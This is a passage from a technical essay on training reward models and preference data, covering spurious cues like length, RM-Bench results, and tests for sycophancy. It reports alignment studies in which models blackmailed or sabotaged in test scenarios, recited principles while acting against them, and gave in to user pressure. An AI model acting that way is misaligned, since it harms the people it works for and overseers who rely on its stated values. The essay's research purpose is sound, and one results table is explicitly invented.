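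When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on correct choices alone, its rationale consistency declined. Multiplying the reward for a correct choice by a reward for matching the experts' reasons raised consistency from 25% to 37%. This judge was also more accurate than the one trained on choices alone, by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. This is better evidence that supplying reasons helps than RightDiff's comparison with other models, because the baseline is the same training without the reasons.

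*R-Align* (2026) calls a correct choice with unsound reasoning "spurious correctness". Expert explanations are expensive, and *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does without them. Its method samples several judgments of the same pair. When two judgments pick the right winner but one justifies it better, the method marks that one as preferred. This gives the model a preference pair in which the reasoning differs but the verdict is the same.

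People's stated reasons can be unreliable too. In choice blindness, someone doesn't notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice, and may defend the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found this in 50 people who compared AI responses, with 200 swapped trials. A reason written after choosing may therefore have played no part in the choice, and a model trained on it would learn the wrong basis for the label. But some people who failed to identify the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so stated reasons have some value. A trainer can check a stated reason by removing the difference it refers to. If an annotator says they preferred a reply for its correct date, the preference should disappear or weaken once both replies have the correct date.

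### The same behavior with different reasons

The clearest result in favor of giving reasons comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. The paper used test scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail or sabotage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate an assistant that always behaved well in similar scenarios, without using preference pairs.

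| Training data | Misaligned behavior in tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of good behavior | 15% |
| Good behavior, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The second and third rows show the same choice, but adding the reasoning reduced misalignment far more. The advice data worked even though it looked much less like the tests and contained only 3 million tokens. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have), the misalignment rate was 19%.

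This experiment tests whether including reasons helps, but it doesn't compare different reasons. The reasoning also came from system prompts that stressed qualities such as honesty and deference to people, so the transcripts may have differed in more than their explanations.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) held the examples fixed and varied the motive behind them. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They wrote one set of documents about clerks who follow a charter, which favors qualified crews that have had little recent work, and another about clerks who maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained models on one set or the other, a stage called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then trained all the models to imitate the same 8,192 decisions, in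 which the charter and profit always favored the same crew, and tested them on cases where the two favored different crews.

| Motive in the documents | Followed that motive after ambiguous examples | After 2% of examples favored the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The figures are for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the models, after 190 million tokens of documents. When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which motive the model applied to new cases. But 164 contrary examples undid most of this effect.

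The weighted-sum model suggests why so few examples mattered. The other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 pushed the model from one motive toward the other. A few well-chosen examples can also support the intended motive. In the second row, the contrary examples favored the charter and halved the share of profit-seeking choices, despite all the documents about profit. For the false-date pairs, this is a reason to add some prompts in which the user gives the correct year before writing a long explanation of why accuracy matters.

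Training a model on documents about a set of principles can still reduce misbehavior when some of its later training examples are bad. Repeating an experiment by Chloe Li and others, Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on answers that followed a set of principles. The model then misbehaved in 6% of tests if it had first been trained on documents about the principles, and in 44% if it hadn't. When they replaced 2% of the answers with ones that broke the principles, these rates rose to 31% and 65%.

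Another of Li's experiments comes closest to changing only the reason. Documents link a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the model then trains on the same examples of liking cream cheese. If the reason matters, the model should come to value affordability or America in general, depending on the documents. Baines and colleagues tried this on six models and included versions without the examples, because documents about America could make a model more pro-American alone. They then calculated how much the combined effect of the documents and examples exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five showed no reliable effect. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability but none for America, while Llama showed the reverse.

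Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that the reason given made even less difference. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the same five rules. One version was given no reason for the rules, one was taught that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one was taught that four of them followed from the fifth, a rule to favor America. The two versions given a reason cited it when asked to explain a choice, but all three behaved much alike on tests of honesty and misalignment. They remained alike after further training rewarded them for breaking a rule.

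Each version had only one run of this initial training, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed. The model was also given an odd reason to avoid harm, which was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A reason that explains what harm is and why it matters to the people affected might generalize better.

### Reciting a principle without acting on it

The charter models show that a model's statements can be misleading about its decisions. After the 2% of contrary examples, the charter-trained model mostly hired the cheapest crew, but its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. When Baines and colleagues trained on the ambiguous decisions with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and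 then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Models also had trouble with rules that no example demonstrated. In one test, the documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents, and the gain shrank when the documents described those clauses without worked cases. The researchers also invented a programming language with eight unusual rules. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that used only four of them reduced the largest model's use of the other four from 75% to 50%. Each rule seems to need its own examples, as in a set of near misses.

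In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Gemini 3 Flash could name the traits it had read about before it reliably showed them. Adding examples helped, but it also taught surface patterns. After training on examples of sensible requests for clarification, the model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The researchers also tried preference pairs, in which the rejected response came from a model without the trait in its instructions. Training on these pairs with a variant of DPO gave no consistent improvement over imitating the good responses.

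Kutasov and colleagues report a closer link between knowledge and action. Among their models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, those that recalled the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test. Training on a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

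The results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are more discouraging. Researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents in which AI systems made good choices and explained why they had avoided the alternative. This helped on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. But after training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, the model did no better overall on realistic tasks that involved taking actions than a model trained without the documents. The researchers used no examples of good behavior after the documents, so the experiment doesn't test principles and examples together.

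*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains on the gap directly by rewarding a model when its stated rules agree with its behavior. Agreement also improved for principles and kinds of request left out of training. Agreement isn't enough, though, because a model can reach it by changing the rule to fit the behavior, as happens in one version of the method.

### Principles before or after the examples

Classroom research suggests that students learn more when they hear the principle after comparing cases. None of these model experiments gave one model the principles before a set of pairs and another model the same principles afterward. In the experiments that used documents to explain the principles, the documents came before the examples. The closest parallel is RightDiff, where the model compares two responses before it writes a rubric, but that order applies to the steps within one judgment, not to training.

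A direct test would need to train at least three models on the same documents and pairs, one with the documents first, one with the documents last, and one with the two mixed together. The mixed model is needed because later training can partly overwrite earlier training, so if the model trained on the documents last did best, the reason might only be that it saw them most recently. The test would also have to measure choices in new situations rather than recall of the documents, which would probably be best in the model that had just been trained on them.

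## Testing whether the intended distinction was learned

Trainers usually set aside some of their preference pairs, train on the rest, and count how often the model ranks the better response higher in the unused pairs. This shows whether the model has learned anything beyond the training pairs, but not which property it judges by, because a surface cue that predicts the label in the training pairs predicts it equally well in the unused ones.

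### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Suppose the accurate reply is also the longer one in 90% of a trainer's pairs. A model that always prefers the longer reply will rank 90% of the held-out pairs correctly. A model that ignores length but misjudges accuracy in one pair in ten will get the same score. However, the first model is right whenever the accurate reply is longer and wrong whenever it is shorter, while the second is right 90% of the time in both cases.

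More generally, if the cue favors the better response in a share $a$ of the pairs, held-out accuracy is

$$A = a\,A_{\text{with}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{against}},$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ is the model's accuracy on those pairs and $A_{\text{against}}$ its accuracy on the rest. If $a$ is 0.95 and $A_{\text{with}}$ is 96%, a fall in $A_{\text{against}}$ from 90% to 20% lowers held-out accuracy only from 95.7% to 92.2%. Few trainers would be alarmed by 92%, which is also what the hotel model scored before the researchers reversed the irrelevant details.

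Public benchmarks can have the same weakness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that earlier benchmarks for reward models often paired a better response from a strong model with a worse one from a weak model. A reward model can do well on such pairs just by recognizing the strong model's style.

### Near transfer, far transfer and readiness to learn

Teachers face a similar problem when an exam resembles the homework. Psychologists call success on such an exam near transfer. Far transfer means applying what one has learned to something that looks unrelated, as when a chess player uses principles of strategy in politics.

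However, transfer can be "far" in several ways. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) classifies transfer studies along nine dimensions and argues that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. For example, the students who invented a crowdedness index for clowns on buses had to apply ratios to a new subject, the stiffness of springs, several weeks after the lesson. The children who repaired a wobbly frame in the museum had learned about braces less than an hour earlier, so success on one of these tests is little evidence of success on the other.

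Transfer can also be negative, meaning that experience with one set of events can hurt performance on related tasks, as the National Academies explain. For a reward model, the equivalent is scoring below 50% when the cue points to the wrong answer. To show that training caused the harm, a trainer also needs the model's score from before training.

People usually take transfer tests alone, without books, colleagues, feedback or a chance to revise. *Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) criticized this and proposed also testing preparation for future learning, which is how well people learn something new when they have the resources to do so. In an example from a talk by Schwartz, Harvard and high school students have to explain the seasons. The two groups may do equally badly from memory but differ greatly if they have a day to learn the answer. This kind of test is closer to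 what some schools want. At a meeting described in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, several school superintendents all said that they wanted students to be able to learn for themselves.

A trainer could test what two models have learned by giving both the same small set of new pairs about drug doses, balanced for length, and comparing how much each improves. If one model already judges by accuracy and the other by length, the first should need fewer pairs to learn the new task.

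### Keeping, removing and reversing a cue

The most direct tests for a model keep the intended feature the same and change the cue. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench this way from 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both right and wrong. For the general-knowledge prompts, the researchers had it insert factual errors, and people checked the results.

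In one near miss, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The researchers produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups.

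- In Easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style, so the cue works as it usually does in training.
- In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style, so the cue is no help.
- In Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so the cue is reversed.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last five rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on a very large set of curated pairs.

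| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
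| The same, with relabeled pairs added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

Normal accuracy measures how well a model recognizes the right answer when style is no help, and the last column roughly measures how much style sways the model. The older Skywork model had the best average in the original study but did worse than chance on Hard comparisons, with only 28.4% accuracy in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did worst when the right answer was the more elaborate one.

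The newer Skywork models show that reward models can largely overcome a bias toward length and formatting. In a test with an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs steadily improved it. Factors other than the pairs also matter, since Hard accuracy was 86.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 70.1% for the Qwen3 model of the same size.

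Later methods have not clearly surpassed these results. The best Skywork model averages 96.0% on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a judge that uses checklists, reference answers and tools as needed, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's average from 89.8% to 91.5%. RightDiff, which separates material from immaterial differences, averages 76.1%. Chen and colleagues say it outperforms all open reward models, but their comparison omits the newer Skywork models.

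Hard accuracy can rise without a model getting better at recognizing right answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's losses on the three groups, changed the pairs' weights accordingly, and retrained the model. The retrained model was less influenced by style but no better at judging content. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

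Wang and colleagues chose weights meant to make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, and the weights had that effect. With more detailed targets, Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6. But this benchmark had guided training, so it was no longer an independent test of the result. On RewardBench 2, which they had not used to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

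### Answers of equal worth

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also tests ties, using 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without scoring red much higher than green. Suppose it gives red 5 points, green 4, violet 3 and brown 2. It has ranked the answers correctly, but the 2-point spread among the correct colors is larger than the 1-point gap between violet and brown. Part of the Ties score depends on avoiding this.

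Such arbitrary preferences matter in reinforcement learning, where a language model may learn to say "red" every time because that answer gets a higher reward than any other correct answer.

Resisting the influence of style and scoring equally good answers equally are quite separate skills. INF-ORM and the smallest new Skywork model have almost the same Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, 54.0% and 54.8%, but their Ties scores are 86.2 and 34.0. The best new Skywork model has far better Hard accuracy than INF-ORM but scores slightly lower on Ties, at 83.9. A trainer who wants a model to ignore length or warmth still needs separate sets of equally good answers that differ in those cues, because answers like the colors of the rainbow do not differ in length or warmth.

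Scores for fixed responses also only partly predict what a language model will write. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between a reward model's RM-Bench accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it, but they tested only four reward models, and the correlation was just short of statistical significance. Malik and colleagues found that performance can be much worse when the reward model and the language model come from different families, even if the reward model scores well.

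For a model trained with DPO, the test result depends on how the trainer scores the responses. On RM-Bench, DPO models trained on four different datasets picked the better response 58% to 62% of the time when each response was scored by how much training had changed its probability. When the score was the trained model's probability alone, accuracy was 45% to 54%. A trainer should therefore also have the model write replies before and after training, and compare their accuracy, length and tone.

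### When a cue leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a test can miss artificial cues. The researchers trained three Llama models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had such a cue. In one dataset, for example, correct answers contained a date and incorrect ones did not. The study compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the correct answers, and KTO, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad. The table gives average accuracy on broader test data at 10% and then at 90%.

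| Pattern in the training data | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about a document contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 30.4%, 31.7% | 31.1%, 30.2% |
| Correct answers come from late in the document | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.2%, 29.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% |
| The correct answer is always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.7%, 20.0% | 30.9%, 28.4% |
| Correct answers in mathematics lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 80.0%, 75.1% | 78.7%, 77.9% |

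Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents, and the preference methods did better in mathematics. Adding more of an artificial pattern often did little harm and sometimes coincided with higher accuracy.

These results are weak evidence that the models ignored the cues. None of the tests compared a correct answer without a date to an incorrect answer with one. A model could have learned to add dates and still answered just as many questions correctly. Counting the unnecessary dates in its answers would have revealed this. The cue was also sometimes relevant. In the example printed in the paper, the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the date is the answer.

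DPO's steady scores on documents may also mean that it changed the models very little. Supervised fine-tuning used a step size almost seven times as large as DPO's. The published table gives no scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell whether the models trained with DPO avoided learning the wrong thing or barely learned anything.

### Agreement in a new setting

A test of agreement with the user needs true claims as well as false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that agreement is often favored where it is appropriate, and they also broke down their results by the kind of claim. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

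| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement much more when the claim was valid, which fits the reassuring interpretation. Chatbot Arena fits it less well, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. The researchers examined the labels without training a model on them, so the figures show which responses the labels favor, not what a model would learn from them. Newly collected pairs may not resemble any of these three datasets.

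The same paper shows why tests should include the conditions in which people will use the model. The researchers gave 14 models messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. A model that passes a test using messages without a profile could still fail in a product that stores information about its users.

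Each of these tests scored a single reply, so they don't measure how a model responds when the user objects to its answer. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 had become more likely to give in when the user objected in a second turn.

### A full test on the false date

A trainer who has used pairs like those about the Berlin Wall could test the model on 200 historical events that don't appear in the training pairs. The trainer should choose events that the model dates correctly when asked plainly, because otherwise the test would mix up the model's preferences with its knowledge. Using the same events in every test makes the scores easier to compare.

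| Test | What the trainer presents | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Cue as in training | The user has the year wrong; the accurate reply is long and the false one short | Accurate reply usually ranked higher |
| Cue removed | The same, but both replies have the same length | About as good |
| Length reversed | The same, but the accurate reply is short and the false one long | About as good |
| Contradiction reversed | The user has the year right, so the false reply contradicts the user; equal lengths | About as good |
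| Equal worth | Two accurate replies, one long and one short | Each ranked higher about half the time |
| Objection to a right answer | The user doubts a correct date that the model has given | The model keeps its answer |
| Objection to a wrong answer | The user doubts a false date placed in the model's earlier reply | The model corrects it |

Some objections should name another year and others should only express doubt, since a model may handle one kind well and the other badly.

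The next table gives invented results for six models as counts out of 200. The column for equal replies shows how many times each model ranked the longer reply higher, so 100 is ideal.

| Model | As in training | Cue removed | Length reversed | User right | Equal replies | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by accuracy | 189 | 186 | 183 | 185 | 104 | 182 | 184 |
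| Judges by accuracy and length | 196 | 181 | 97 | 179 | 173 | 178 | 180 |
| Judges by length alone | 194 | 103 | 9 | 98 | 191 | 141 | 137 |
| Dislikes length | 152 | 180 | 195 | 178 | 29 | 179 | 181 |
| Contradicts users | 192 | 190 | 186 | 34 | 101 | 188 | 41 |
| Gives in to objections | 188 | 187 | 184 | 186 | 98 | 87 | 190 |

If the accurate reply was longer in 90% of the original pairs, the model that judges by accuracy would get about 94% of held-out pairs right, and the one that also judges by length would get about 93%. On the reversed test, their scores differ by 86 pairs out of 200.

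The model that judges by both accuracy and length does well when the replies are the same length, so its training pairs did teach it something about dates. The problem is that the better reply in those pairs was usually longer. The trainer should balance length across the training set and add pairs in which a long reply and a short reply are tied.

Training on ties won't be enough to correct the model that judges by length alone. It scores at chance when length doesn't indicate the better reply, which suggests that the replies in most of its training pairs differed in style but not in facts. The trainer also needs near misses, pairs in which the replies differ mainly in the date.

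The model that penalizes length scores highest on the reversed test, but its low scores on equal replies and on pairs like those in training show that it has overcorrected. Its training set probably has too many pairs in which the worse reply is long and attractive, and replacing some of them with ties should help.

The model that contradicts users passes every test in which the user has the year wrong, but it fails when the user is right and defends false dates against correct objections. Its training prompts probably all contained a false year, so it also needs training on prompts with the correct year.

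The single-turn results don't show which model yields to objections. As with OLMo 3, the cause may be the models that wrote the replies, so the trainer should test how those models respond to objections.

Small differences between counts can be due to chance. A model that guesses will get about 86 to 114 of 200 pairs right in 95% of tests, and two scores near 185 can easily differ by 10. In the pairs of equal replies, the model may also score some long replies far too high and others far too low, and these errors can cancel out in the count. The trainer should therefore also check that the typical score gap between two accurate replies is much smaller than the gap between an accurate reply and a false one.

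After changing the pairs, the trainer should retrain from the original starting point and test the new model on different events and on other kinds of fact, such as quotations or drug doses.
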